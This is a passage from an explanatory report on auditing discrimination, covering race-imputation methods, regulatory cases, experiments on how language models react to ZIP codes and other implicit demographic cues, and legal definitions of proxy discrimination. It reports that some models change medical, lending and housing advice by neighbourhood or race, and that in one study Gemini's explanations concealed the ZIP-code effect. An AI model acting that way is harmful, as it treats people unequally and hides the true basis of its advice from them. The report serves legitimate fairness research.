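Weighting works here only because the lender approves both groups at the same rate within each district. Suppose it instead approves 72% of group A and 62% of group B in North, and 48% and 38% in South. The districts' overall rates are still 70% and 40%, so both methods give the same answers as before. But the lender now approves 67.2% of group A and 42.8% of group B, a gap of 24.4 points.

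| Difference within each district | True gap | Gap from labels | Gap from weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 30 | 18 |
| 10 points in favour of group A | 24.4 | 30 | 18 |
| 20 points in favour of group A | 30.8 | 30 | 18 |
| 10 points in favour of group B | 11.6 | 30 | 18 |

An auditor with only addresses cannot detect unequal treatment of neighbours. In this town, the weighted gap is off by 0.64 points for every point of difference within the districts. In a town without segregation, everyone would have a 50% probability of belonging to group B, so the weighted gap would be zero whatever the lender did.

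*Fairness under unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) analyses both methods. According to Xin and colleagues' summary, the paper traces the errors to differences between places, for instance when areas where most people belong to one group are also poorer, and differences within places, such as a lender favouring minority applicants over their neighbours. The table contains both. The 12-point difference between the labelled and weighted gaps comes from the contrast between the districts, and the rest of the error comes from differences within them.

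Chen and colleagues also found that the results depend heavily on the probability auditors require before they label someone. In the town, an auditor would label everybody if the required probability were 80% and nobody if it were 81%.

### Car insurance in North Carolina

Xin and colleagues tested imputed race on real people, using the self-reported race in North Carolina's public voter file. They took 1,851,858 voters with driving licences from the 100 ZIP codes with the most voters, and used BIFSG to assign each voter to the most probable racial group.

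The car insurance prices came from a comparison website, which gives average monthly premiums by ZIP code, age and gender. All the prices are for a driver with a clean record, good credit, minimum cover and a 2017 Honda Accord. Each voter's premium is therefore the average for their ZIP code, age and gender, and it can differ by race only because of those three factors.

The labels for Black and white voters were as follows.

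| | Labelled Black | Labelled white | Other label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | 280,480 | 140,072 | 13,273 | 433,825 |
| White voters | 82,036 | 1,126,267 | 29,865 | 1,238,168 |

The paper's 73.9% accuracy for Black voters is the share of people BIFSG labelled Black who are Black, not the share of Black voters it labelled correctly. BIFSG labelled only about 65% of Black voters as Black, and labelled 32% of them as white.

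An audit of this kind usually fits a regression, which here estimates how much more each group pays than white voters do. Xin and colleagues show what happens to these estimates when the labels contain mistakes. If the mistakes are otherwise unrelated to price, the average for the people with label j is

Σ n(k→j) β(k) / ñ(j)

where β(k) is the true extra cost for group k, n(k→j) is the number of members of group k with label j, and ñ(j) is the total number of people with that label. Each estimate is thus a mixture of the true figures for several groups.

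When race was self-reported, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. The table of results gives no unit, but the premiums are monthly. The group labelled Black includes white voters, who lower the group's average extra premium to $2.08. The group labelled white includes Black voters and members of other groups, who raise its average extra premium from zero to $0.37. This mixing alone would therefore shrink the gap to $1.71.

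The gap that an auditor would actually find with the imputed labels was $3.42, which is 29% too high.

| Extra monthly premium compared with white voters | Self-reported race | Effect of mixing alone | Imputed race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

The imputed gap exceeds the mixing figure because the mistakes depend on where people live. BIFSG tends to give people the race of most of their neighbours, so it is more likely to label Black voters in mostly white ZIP codes as white, and white voters in mostly Black ZIP codes as Black. Premiums also vary by ZIP code, so the labels sort people partly by price. This sorting outweighed the mixing for Black voters, but not for Asian or Hispanic voters.

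A second analysis compared the 100 ZIP codes. For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had above the number expected from the statewide share, the overcount of Black voters rose by about 22. (The paper defines this error as actual minus labelled, but its intercepts fit only labelled minus actual.) Adjusting for local income, poverty and unemployment reduced the figure to 18. The labelling errors that racial composition did not explain were still related to premiums.

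Controlling for other factors did not remove the overestimate either. With age and gender in the regression, the Black–white gap was $2.55 using reported race and $3.26 using imputed race. Adding the three local economic measures reduced these to $1.74 and $2.27, so the imputed figure was still about 30% too high. But with all these controls, the imputed and reported figures for Asian and Hispanic voters were within six cents of each other.

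These data probably show a stronger effect of place than most audits would, because the premiums contain nothing about individual drivers. But the direction of the error is uncertain in other data too. Xin and colleagues cite two studies of mortgages in which BISG exaggerated racial gaps, and a study of loan approvals in which it understated them. They also prove that mixing the groups always narrows the differences between them if as many Black people are labelled white as white people are labelled Black. In North Carolina, 140,072 Black people were labelled white and 82,036 white people were labelled Black, and the gap with real premiums widened. An auditor therefore cannot correct for imputation by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

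### Bounds, surnames and third parties

One remedy is to report a range for the gap between groups. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2022) show that names and addresses generally do not determine this gap, and they calculate the smallest and largest values consistent with the data.

In the town, the lender approved 350 people in North, who could include anywhere from none to all of the 100 group B applicants there. It approved 200 people in South, where only 100 applicants belong to group A, so between 100 and 200 of those approvals went to group B. In total, group B received between 100 and 300 of the 550 approvals. The gap could therefore be anything from 70 points in favour of group A to 10 points in favour of group B.

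This range holds as long as the group shares are right, but it is too wide to be much use. It narrows when the auditor can identify people's groups more reliably. If each district were 95% one group, with the same approval rates of 70% and 40%, the gap would be between 20 and 40 points. Elzayn and colleagues (2025) used bounds of this kind to study racial disparities in American tax audits.

McCartan and colleagues (2025) obtain a single answer by making a stronger assumption. Their method, BIRDiE, uses surnames to separate the effect of race from the effect of place. Suppose two thirds of the applicants in South have surnames that indicate a 90% chance of belonging to group B, and the rest have surnames that indicate a 60% chance. If the lender approves 48% of group A and 38% of group B, it will approve 39% of the applicants with the first kind of surname and 42% of those with the second.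 The approval rate falls by 3 points when the share of group B rises by 30 points. Extending that line gives 38% for people who are certain to belong to group B and 48% for people who are certain not to, which are the true rates. The same calculation in North would give the correct overall gap of 24.4 points.

The calculation works only if surnames are unrelated to approval among people of the same race in the same place, after accounting for any other recorded factors. This assumption would fail if loan officers reacted to the surname itself, or if the members of group B with the most distinctive surnames were poorer than the rest, perhaps because many were recent immigrants.

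Another option is to have a trusted third party hold the true data. Xin and colleagues point to British government work on these "data intermediaries", which link customers' records to demographic data and return only the test results, so the company never sees anyone's race. The DUO audit worked in much the same way, with the Dutch statistics office supplying the group totals. This avoids the errors of guessing, but the third party needs accurate data and permission to link the records. Auditors are also limited to the breakdowns it provides, as they were in the DUO case.

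### Asking a language model

A newer method is to give a language model someone's name and county and ask for their most likely race. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) tested this on voters who had reported their race, using samples with equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters.

| Method | Correct in Florida | Correct in North Carolina | Black voters identified in Florida | Black voters identified in North Carolina |
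|---|---|---|---|---|
| BISG with first and middle names | 78.0% | 78.4% | 67.0% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 83.8% | 83.5% | 81.7% | 80.0% |

The model does not seem to have memorized individual voters from its training data. It was 81.8% accurate for North Carolinians who first registered in 2025 and 84.5% accurate for those who had registered by 2010, a difference that could be due to chance in samples of this size.

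Results depend on the model, however. Dasanaike compared 35 models in four states, each at the lowest reasoning setting it accepted. Thirty did better than ordinary BISG in every state, but only Gemini 3.8 Flash did better in every state than the version of BISG that uses first and middle names. Newer models were not always better, and more reasoning sometimes made results worse. With high reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini labelled 91% of a balanced sample as white.

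Who gets the wrong label matters more to an audit than how many people do. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) found that BISG mislabelled about 40% of Black voters in North Carolina's poorest neighbourhoods and more than 65% in its richest. Black and white Americans share many surnames, so BISG has to rely on the address, and it tends to label Black residents of wealthy, mostly white areas as white. An audit would then count a lender's treatment of many better-off Black customers as treatment of white customers.

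The January paper found no statistically significant pattern of this kind for Gemini, but the October paper, which covers more states, found one. The figures in the table, converted from the paper's coefficients, show how much the odds of labelling a Black voter as white rise with each additional $10,000 of neighbourhood income.

| State | BISG | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | 18% | 7% |
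| Alabama | 22% | 9% |
| South Carolina | 30% | 15% |
| Florida | 9% | 11% |

The language model roughly halves the problem in three states but does not help in Florida. For Hispanic voters, it brings no overall improvement. According to Dasanaike, this is because Hispanic voters with names that sound white tend to live in wealthier areas, so even a method that ignored addresses would make more mistakes there.

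Dasanaike also used each method to estimate differences between Black and white voters, and compared the estimates with the true figures. The numbers below are in percentage points, and a minus sign means the share is lower among Black voters.

| Difference | State | True | BISG | BISG with BIRDiE | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered as a Democrat | Florida | 53.1 | 20.8 | 62.9 | 38.9 |
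| Registered as a Democrat | North Carolina | 58.3 | 17.4 | 61.1 | 40.5 |
| Lives in a higher-income area | Florida | −28.6 | −12.4 | −40.0 | −24.1 |
| Lives in a higher-income area | North Carolina | −15.8 | −7.5 | −26.7 | −14.9 |

BIRDiE comes closest for party registration but overshoots for neighbourhood income. The income result doesn't test the method at its best, because Dasanaike left location out of BIRDiE's model of the outcome. This assumes that, among people of the same race, outcomes don't depend on where they live, which cannot be true when the outcome is whether someone lives in a rich area. An auditor would make the same mistake by leaving location out when testing a price or decision that depends on the address.

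Gemini gives the best estimates for neighbourhood income, but it misses more than a quarter of the gap in party registration. Four correct labels out of five are not enough to measure a difference accurately. The usual methods of expressing uncertainty do not solve this. Dasanaike trained a smaller model on Gemini's labels to obtain probabilities, then used those probabilities to calculate 95% intervals for the difference between each minority group and white voters. The intervals contained the true value in five of twelve comparisons of turnout and neighbourhood income, and in none of six comparisons of party registration.

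BISG understated the geographic differences in Dasanaike's analysis, while Xin and colleagues found that BIFSG overstated the Black–white difference in premiums. One likely reason is that they used areas of different sizes. Dasanaike used the racial make-up of whole counties, which cannot separate rich and poor neighbourhoods within a county. Xin and colleagues used ZIP codes, the same areas that determined the premiums.

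Using a commercial language model also means sending customers' names to another company. An auditor can avoid this by running a downloadable model such as DeepSeek-V4, which Dasanaike found to be about as accurate, with its reasoning mode on, as BISG with first and middle names. In Europe, a guess at someone's race would be sensitive data by Papageorgiou's argument, whatever method produced it.

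### Imputed race in enforcement

American regulators have used estimates of borrowers' race to bring cases against lenders. In December 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Department of Justice ordered Ally, a car lender, to pay $80 million to borrowers harmed by discriminatory loan pricing. Car lenders generally may not collect applicants' race, so the regulators estimated it. Similar cases against Honda, Fifth Third Bank and Toyota Motor Credit followed in 2015 and 2016.

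A study for a lenders' trade association reported in 2014 that BISG exaggerated racial gaps. The concern was reasonable, and Zhang (2018) later found the same tendency in mortgage data. In 2015 the Republican staff of a House committee published a report with "junk science" in its title. That phrase goes too far, because imputed race can reveal real disparities and can also understate them. In the town, the weighted estimate is exactly right if the lender treats neighbours alike.

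Imputed race is less suitable for deciding which individuals to compensate. With labels like those in North Carolina, a regulator that paid everyone labelled Black would miss 35% of the Black borrowers, and about 22% of the people it paid would be white.

A Colorado law of 2021 forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, or models based on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate. In September 2023 the state's insurance division published a draft regulation, which Xin and colleagues describe, that would require life insurers to test themselves each year. An insurer would use BIFSG to infer applicants' race, then run regressions on approvals and premiums, controlling for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use. If a racial gap was statistically significant and larger than a set threshold, the insurer would have to test individual variables to find the cause.

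In March 2026, Xin and colleagues still described this as a draft. Their results suggest that an insurer close to the threshold could pass or fail because of labelling errors. They recommend treating such a test as a diagnostic tool instead of a definitive measure of discrimination.

In June 2024, the insurers' trade association proposed an alternative that would give companies more choice over methods and control variables, and would look only for gaps that remain after controlling for the model's own output. The second change could defeat the purpose of the test. The town insurer that charges 108 in North and 142 in South would pass, because it charges the same price to everyone with the same model output, even though most of the difference between its two prices comes from using the district to guess people's group.

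New York's insurance regulator has not prescribed a method for inferring race. In Circular Letter No. 7 of July 2024, it encourages insurers to measure whether their pricing and underwriting harm protected groups disproportionately. It does not expect them to collect new data on race, and lets them use data they already have or infer race with "accepted statistical methodologies". Labelling people and weighting them by probability could both qualify, but for the same decisions by the town's lender, the first would give a gap of 30 points and the second a gap of 18.

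## Do language models act on an address?

An auditor can check each input to a form-based scoring rule, but a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write replies, has no fixed list of inputs to check. If a lender gives it an applicant's letter, a postcode, a school, a bus route or a turn of phrase could indicate where she lives. The model can learn what a postcode suggests without seeing the lender's past decisions, because people have written a great deal about rich and poor neighbourhoods.

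A résumé can still contain clues to a candidate's background after the obvious identifiers are deleted. For *Beyond the Name* (2026), researchers wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and expanded them into 620 versions. All the versions stated the same level of English and differed only in sentences about community involvement, activities and interests. An employer cannot remove the clues in such sentences by deleting particular fields, because they are spread through the text.

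Auditors can still edit one clue at a time, as in the attribute-flip test.

### One headache and twelve ZIP codes

*Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) tested this with medical advice from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Every patient described the same two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes. These symptoms can indicate raised pressure inside the skull, which needs urgent attention. Each model had to rate the severity, recommend either the emergency room, a doctor's appointment or self-care, and explain its reasoning.

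In the main test, the patient added one sentence giving a ZIP code. Wong used six pairs of ZIP codes, each with one rich and one poor area, and took the median household incomes from the census. Gemini answered 150 times for each ZIP code and the other two models 80 times. The table shows how often Gemini recommended the emergency room.

| Pair | Income in rich area relative to poor area | Rich ZIP code | Poor ZIP code | Gap |
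|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 6.6 times | 60.7% | 76.7% | 16.0 points |
| Houston | 5.8 times | 58.0% | 68.0% | 10.0 points |
| Bay Area | 4.6 times | 58.0% | 70.7% | 12.7 points |
| Chicago | 3.7 times | 70.0% | 77.3% | 7.3 points |
| Philadelphia | 3.2 times | 72.0% | 82.0% | 10.0 points |
| Washington DC | 2.4 times | 63.3% | 76.0% | 12.7 points |
| All | | 63.7% | 75.1% | 11.4 points |

Each pair's gap has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so Chicago's gap could be due to chance and the differences between cities mean little. But all six gaps are in the same direction, and chance alone would produce an overall gap this large about once in seven million tries. When Wong repeated the test with a setting that makes answers less random, the overall gap was 11.9 points, and five pairs had gaps in the same direction as before.

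Claude's gap was −0.1 points. GPT's was 2.0 points, but the poor ZIP code had the higher rate in only two of the six pairs, so Wong does not count it as a reliable effect.

In a test with 30 answers per description, all three models changed how often they sent patients to the emergency room when patients stated their circumstances. Gemini sent 23% of patients who said they lived in one of the city's nicer postcodes and 73% of those who said they lived in public housing. Claude sent 63% of those with private insurance from a job in finance and 100% of the uninsured. GPT's rates varied less, from 87% to 100%, and had no clear direction, since the patients at both ends were uninsured (those at 87% also worked two jobs).

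The ZIP code results for Claude and GPT are weaker evidence than they look. With 480 answers on each side, a 2-point gap would reach the significance level that Wong reports for GPT only if the model gave nearly everyone the same recommendation. GPT must therefore have sent about 98% of patients to the emergency room, and similar arithmetic puts Claude close to 100%. Those rates left little or no room for a poor ZIP code to raise them, though a rich one could still have lowered them, as private insurance did for Claude. The test therefore rules out a strong reaction to the ZIP code but not a mild one.

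### Explanations that do not mention the ZIP code

Wong searched 2,100 explanations that Gemini gave to patients who included a ZIP code. None mentioned income, cost, access to care, location or the ZIP code. They repeated the same medical warning signs while the recommendations changed. When patients stated their circumstances, Gemini's average severity rating also stayed nearly the same, between 7.8 and 8.0 out of 10, even as the share of patients it sent to the emergency room rose from 23% to 73%.

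Wong then told the models to assess urgency independently of the patient's occupation, insurance or place of residence. Gemini's gap between poor and rich ZIP codes fell from 11.4 to 5.8 points, but it widened in the Bay Area. For stated circumstances, the gap between the lowest and highest rates fell from 50 to 17 points for Gemini, from 37 to 0 for Claude and from 13 to 7 for GPT.

The models were also instructed to base urgency on the worst plausible cause of the symptoms. That alone could push more patients of every kind towards the emergency room and shrink the gaps, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the models' treatment of status changed.

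### Do poorer patients need emergency care more?

Gemini's behaviour has a reasonable defence. In the United States, an uninsured patient may be unable to get a timely appointment with a specialist, while an emergency department must treat people whether or not they can pay. Doctors routinely take this into account. Wong thinks an assumption of this kind is the most likely reason for the pattern, though the only evidence for it is the direction of the gap.

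Wong accepts that the emergency room may be the right choice for these patients, but gives four reasons why the behaviour is still hard to defend. A ZIP code describes a population, and these patients never said they couldn't pay. A doctor who takes poor access to care into account can say so and be corrected, but patients using Gemini can't contest an assumption they don't know about. The patients also asked whether their symptoms were dangerous, which does not depend on money. Finally, the symptoms call for urgent assessment in anyone, yet Gemini sent only 58% to 72% of patients from rich ZIP codes to the emergency room.

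The last reason is the most persuasive, because better access to a specialist next week doesn't help someone who needs assessment today. If it is right, the richer patients are the ones at medical risk, and an auditor looking for harm to the poor might overlook them. But it depends on a medical judgement about which recommendation is right, and Wong did not test the models against one, so the data show only that Gemini was inconsistent.

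The results do not establish what Gemini was reacting to. Wong argues that it responds to income rather than the fame of certain neighbourhoods, because the gap also appears between pairs of little-known ZIP codes in Houston, Philadelphia and Chicago. But those three pairs had the smallest gaps, and Washington had one of the largest despite having the smallest difference in income. Wong did not control for racial composition or population density, so race could account for some of the effect. The study covers one set of symptoms and three cheaper models that companies use for large volumes of requests.

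A language model can also infer location from clues other than an address. In a companion study, *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026), a model gave different advice for the same symptoms depending on the language of the request, because it treated the language as a sign of where the patient lived. The study recommends telling the model the patient's location so that it doesn't have to infer it.

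### Mortgages in two neighbourhoods

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested how language models decide mortgage applications, separating the effect of an area's racial makeup from that of its income. They took 8,373 real applications from 2023 that American lenders had refused, all for homes in areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. Each model assessed each application twice, once as recorded and once with the area's details replaced by those of a mostly white area with a similar income level in the same metropolitan region. The applicant's income, debts and loan stayed the same.

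The study tested four small open models, with and without instructions against bias. The table shows how much more often each model refused the version from the minority area, in percentage points, averaged over five states and three groups.

| Model | No instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair-lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
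| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | near 0 | 1.8 |

The largest gap was in Llama-3.1-8B's decisions for mostly Hispanic areas in New York, where it refused 54.7% of applications in the original version and 34.0% in the other. No instruction helped all four models. The examiner instruction made three of them worse, although it included a warning that letting a neighbourhood's demographics influence a decision would be illegal.

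Mistral would pass an audit of its decisions almost everywhere, but would fail if the audit also covered the reasons it gives. American lenders explain refusals with nine standard codes, and Agarwal and colleagues compared the codes for applications that a model had refused in both versions. For Hispanic areas in New York, Mistral gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the original applications and 2.56 for the altered ones. It cited "Other", a code that doesn't help applicants learn what to fix, in 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the altered versions. Llama-Open-Finance-8B cited credit history more often for some minority areas, although the applications contained no information about it.

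The text in this test stated the percentage of minority residents in the area, which an address does not. The test therefore shows how models use a neighbourhood's racial make-up when they are given it, but not whether they would infer it from a street name. The text did not name the minority group, so the different gaps for Black, Hispanic and Asian areas must come from differences in the applications or the percentages. The applications also lacked credit scores and savings, which may have led the models to give the neighbourhood more weight.

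### Stated hardship and a poor ZIP code

Stated and implied status can have opposite effects. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) invented 30,000 college applicants whose grades, test scores and family circumstances followed realistic patterns. They used about 5 million prompts to ask four open models to admit or reject applicants to 60 American colleges. One model rejected nearly everyone, so the main results come from the other three.

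When the prompt did not give the college's exact acceptance rate, applicants who qualified for a fee waiver, a sign of low income, had 1.86 to 5.87 times the odds of admission of otherwise similar applicants who did not. ZIP code had a much smaller effect, which favoured applicants from richer areas. Moving up one of five ZIP-code income bands raised the odds by 3% to 8%, which compounds to roughly 13% to 36% from the poorest band to the richest.

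Even that small effect is uncertain. Nghiem and colleagues compared different applicants, rather than the same applicant with two ZIP codes, and controlled for academic performance in five broad bands. Richer applicants had better test scores on average, so within each band, those from richer ZIP codes may have been slightly stronger.

The models' explanations are consistent with the small effect. When asked for reasons in a separate run, the models mentioned whether the applicant's parents had gone to college in 66.8% of a sample of 60,000 explanations, the fee waiver in 43.9% and the ZIP code in 5.1%. But asking for reasons changed the decisions. Two models admitted fewer applicants, and the one that had rejected nearly everyone began to admit people at plausible rates. An auditor who adds a request for reasons may therefore be testing a different system from the one the college uses.

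### Choosing a neighbourhood for the buyer

A model can also produce addresses. Racial steering, which is illegal in the United States, is the practice of directing home buyers to different areas because of their race. Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, asked seven models to recommend five ZIP codes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York. The buyer was Black, Hispanic, white or of unstated race. Some prompts added preferences, such as a short commute or a good area for a family, and some also asked the model to work out the buyer's priorities first. The study ran each combination 20 times and collected 20,160 answers.

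The researchers measured steering by correlating how often a model recommended each ZIP code with the share of its residents who were of the buyer's race. With race alone, at least one model steered buyers towards areas with more residents of their own race in nearly every case. For Black buyers outside Los Angeles, usually only one model did so, and one significant result among seven models could be due to chance.

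Adding preferences usually increased the number of models that steered. In Chicago, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 recommended mostly Black ZIP codes on the South Side to Black families. These ZIP codes often scored low on the study's measure of opportunity, which was based on income, poverty and housing. For other families with the same preferences, the two models mainly recommended the North Side. In Houston, the pattern for Black buyers disappeared or reversed once they stated preferences, so a result from one city may not hold in another. All seven models are now old. The prompts also stated the buyer's race, so the study does not show what would happen if a model had to infer it.

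### Clues in how people write

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, looked at clues that users give unintentionally. They used 8,011 real conversations between various chatbots and 1,396 people, who had separately recorded their age, sex, ethnicity and other details. They placed each conversation before the same set of questions about medicine, law, government benefits, politics and salaries. The correct answers did not depend on who was asking.

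Two open models, Llama3 70B and Qwen3 32B, gave significantly different answers to Black and white users, and to men and women, on more than half the questions in some subjects. Their answers also varied with the region where a user lived. The differences were detectable but could be small. In salary advice, where non-white users tended to receive lower figures than white users, the largest average gap was just over $400.

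Kearney and colleagues did not separate style from content. Some users may have stated their identity in the earlier conversation, and people from different groups may have discussed different topics. An auditor who wants to remove the difference needs to know its source, though the source hardly matters to someone using a chatbot.

### Designing a test for free text

Wong's results show why an audit should vary implied as well as stated status. Testing only one implied clue is also risky. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled race in four ways: a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation and an outright statement. They used 14.8 million prompts to ask three models, including GPT-5.2, for health, salary or legal advice.

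In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, at least two clues produced significant but opposite results about which race the model favoured. An auditor using a single clue would have found a different direction from the majority of clues 32.4% of the time. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several realistic clues and reporting each result separately. They did not test addresses, but a postcode also carries several kinds of information.

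A clue to a user's group may change a model's answers even when the model doesn't identify the group. When Tonneau and colleagues asked one of the models, OLMo2-7B, to guess users' race, it never guessed that users writing in African American English were Black. Yet the dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models. Asking a model what it infers from a postcode is therefore no substitute for testing whether the postcode changes its decisions.

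Breaking the text down into variables doesn't fully solve the problem. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) built 60,884 synthetic résumés and divided the effect of gender or race on a model's scores into three parts: an effect through education and experience, an effect through the applicant's name and home state, and a direct effect. They found a direct effect in 49 of 80 tests in which the résumé stated neither gender nor race and had no photograph. The model had only the résumé, so unless the estimate was wrong, this effect must have come through details that the researchers' variables did not fully capture.

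An audit's result depends as much on which output it measures as on which clue it varies. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five models matched male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. The models estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for the male versions in every combination of model and recruiter role, but their job recommendations leaned only slightly towards management for men. Part of the salary gap came from adjectives that differed between the versions, such as "decisive" and "empathetic", rather than from the name or pronouns.

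Some careful tests find no significant effect of an applicant's name. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran specified 36 comparisons in advance across hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only in the name. No difference remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. Switching between rating and ranking the applicants made about as much difference as changing the names, so an auditor should ask for the output in the form the organisation will use.

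An auditor should record both decisions and explanations, since Wong found a gap only in decisions, while Agarwal and colleagues found one in Mistral's explanations but hardly any in its decisions. It also makes sense to run the test with and without asking for explanations, because Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), who tested 18 models on Singaporean résumés in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, warn that asking for them may increase bias.

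An audit should include some cases that could go either way. Wong abandoned a trial using abdominal symptoms because the models sent every patient to the emergency room. Kearney and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain. Such questions make a small bias easier to detect, but the gap will be larger than it would be across ordinary cases. The auditor therefore also needs a representative sample to estimate how many people the bias affects.

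The results apply only to the version tested. Within three months of Wong's paper, Google announced three newer versions of Gemini, in *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Doshi, July 2026), *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash* (Doshi, August 2026) and *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* (Doshi and Popa, September 2026). A hospital that switched to one of them would have to run the ZIP code test again.

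## When does relying on a proxy count as discrimination?

The lender in the two-district town approves 70% of applicants in North and 40% in South without knowing anyone's group. It therefore approves 64% of group A and 46% of group B. Suppose each district has its own ZIP code, and the lender's model learned from past loans that people in South repay less often. Whether the lender discriminates against group B depends on which definition of proxy discrimination we use.

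### Four definitions and one lender

The broadest definition of a proxy requires only a correlation. Tschantz quotes the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who says that ZIP code "of course is a proxy for race in our segregated society". District and group have a correlation of 0.6 in the town, so the ZIP code would count as a proxy even if the lender never used it in a decision.

A second definition, shared by Datta and colleagues and Kilbertus and colleagues, also requires the proxy to affect the decision. The town's ZIP code does, since moving from South to North raises an applicant's chance of a loan by 30 percentage points. The two groups can disagree when a proxy's effects cancel out. If a lender took 10 points off an applicant's score for living in South and added 10 for living near a railway station that only South has, Datta and colleagues would still count the ZIP code as an influence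 on the score, but Kilbertus and colleagues would not, because moving an applicant to South would leave her score unchanged.

Kilbertus and colleagues also require the protected attribute to be a cause of the proxy, which Tschantz thinks is too narrow. An employer that wanted to avoid workers with high medical costs could ask applicants whether they were willing to gather shopping carts. Good health causes both willingness and low medical costs, so the question sorts applicants by their likely costs even though those costs do not cause their willingness.

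Prince and Schwarcz call a neutral practice proxy discrimination if it harms a protected group disproportionately and is useful "at least in part" because of that fact. To apply this definition to the town, we need to know who repays. The table shows three possibilities.

| What affects repayment | A in North | B in North | A in South | B in South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District only | 70% | 70% | 40% | 40% |
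| Group only | 80% | 30% | 80% | 30% |
| Both | 75% | 50% | 60% | 35% |

In all three cases, 70% of people in North and 40% in South repay. The lender has no data on groups, so it would see the same records and build the same model each time. In the first case, the ZIP code is useful for reasons unrelated to group, and the harm to group B is a side effect. In the second, it is useful only because it reveals the group. In the third, half of the 30-point difference between the districts comes from the group, which meets the "at least in part" condition.

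The same feature can be a proxy for one attribute and not for another. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for better access to genetic cancer-risk tests for African Americans. The higher price disproportionately affects African Americans and people with a genetic risk of cancer. But membership predicts claims because it reveals genetic risk, so the insurer is discriminating by genetics and probably not by race.

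The narrowest definition requires intent. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman, in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (2025), finds it in American constitutional law. Massachusetts gave military veterans a lifelong preference for civil service jobs at a time when 97.7% of veterans were men. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that this was sex discrimination only if the legislature had chosen the policy "because of" the harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it. By this standard, whichever row of the table is true, the town's lender discriminated only if someone put the ZIP code into the model to keep out group B.

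### Comparing the definitions

Tschantz breaks these definitions and others into seven elements. There is better reason to call a case proxy discrimination when it has more of these elements and has them more strongly.

| Element | What it requires | The town's lender |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The ZIP code can reveal the group | Yes |
| Use | The ZIP code affects decisions | Yes |
| Target unused | The model does not use the group itself | Yes |
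| Bottom-line impact | Decisions differ by group | Yes, 64% and 46% |
| Consequential use | Using the ZIP code produces that difference | Yes |
| Capacity-induced use | The model uses the ZIP code because it reveals the group | Depends on who repays |
| Substitution | The model uses the ZIP code because it cannot use the group | Depends on who repays |

The first definition requires only capacity, and the second requires capacity and use. Prince and Schwarcz's definition is about capacity-induced use. If only the group affects repayment, a model given people's group membership would ignore the ZIP code, so the last two elements are present. If only the district affects repayment, the model would keep the ZIP code and ignore group membership, so both elements are absent.

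Tschantz treats intent as one way of specifying why a lender uses a proxy or what it hopes to achieve, not as a separate element in this list. Intent can exist without any bottom-line impact, as with the lender described earlier that approved keen borrowers in North and reluctant ones in South.

Tschantz concludes that no subset of the elements of proxy discrimination is clearly necessary and sufficient. People also object to proxies for different reasons. Some object because the results are the same as if a lender had used race, which means the results are what to measure. Others think a company should not do indirectly what the law forbids it to do directly, which makes the reason for using the proxy more important.

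The legal scholars Larry Alexander and Kevin Cole hesitate to condemn some proxies. In their view, one reason to forbid even accurate discrimination is that openly using race reinforces contempt for a group, and a proxy nobody has noticed does not do that. The weakness of this position is that it gives a lender a reason not to learn why its model works, since the excuse disappears once it knows.

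### Should we treat the ZIP code as if it were race?

Hellman argues that no example can show which definition is correct, because each matches a way people use the word. She tests the definitions on a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease and on a bank much like the town's lender. The bank's algorithm uses ZIP codes and disproportionately excludes Black and Latino borrowers, though no one intended it to.

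Hellman argues that Prince and Schwarcz's account covers the Facebook group but not the bank, because ZIP codes also reflect wealth and would still predict repayment after controlling for race. Her objection works if the proxy's usefulness must come entirely from the protected attribute, which is how she describes their view. It is weaker against their own wording, which requires only that the usefulness come "at least in part" from that attribute and so would cover the third row of the table.

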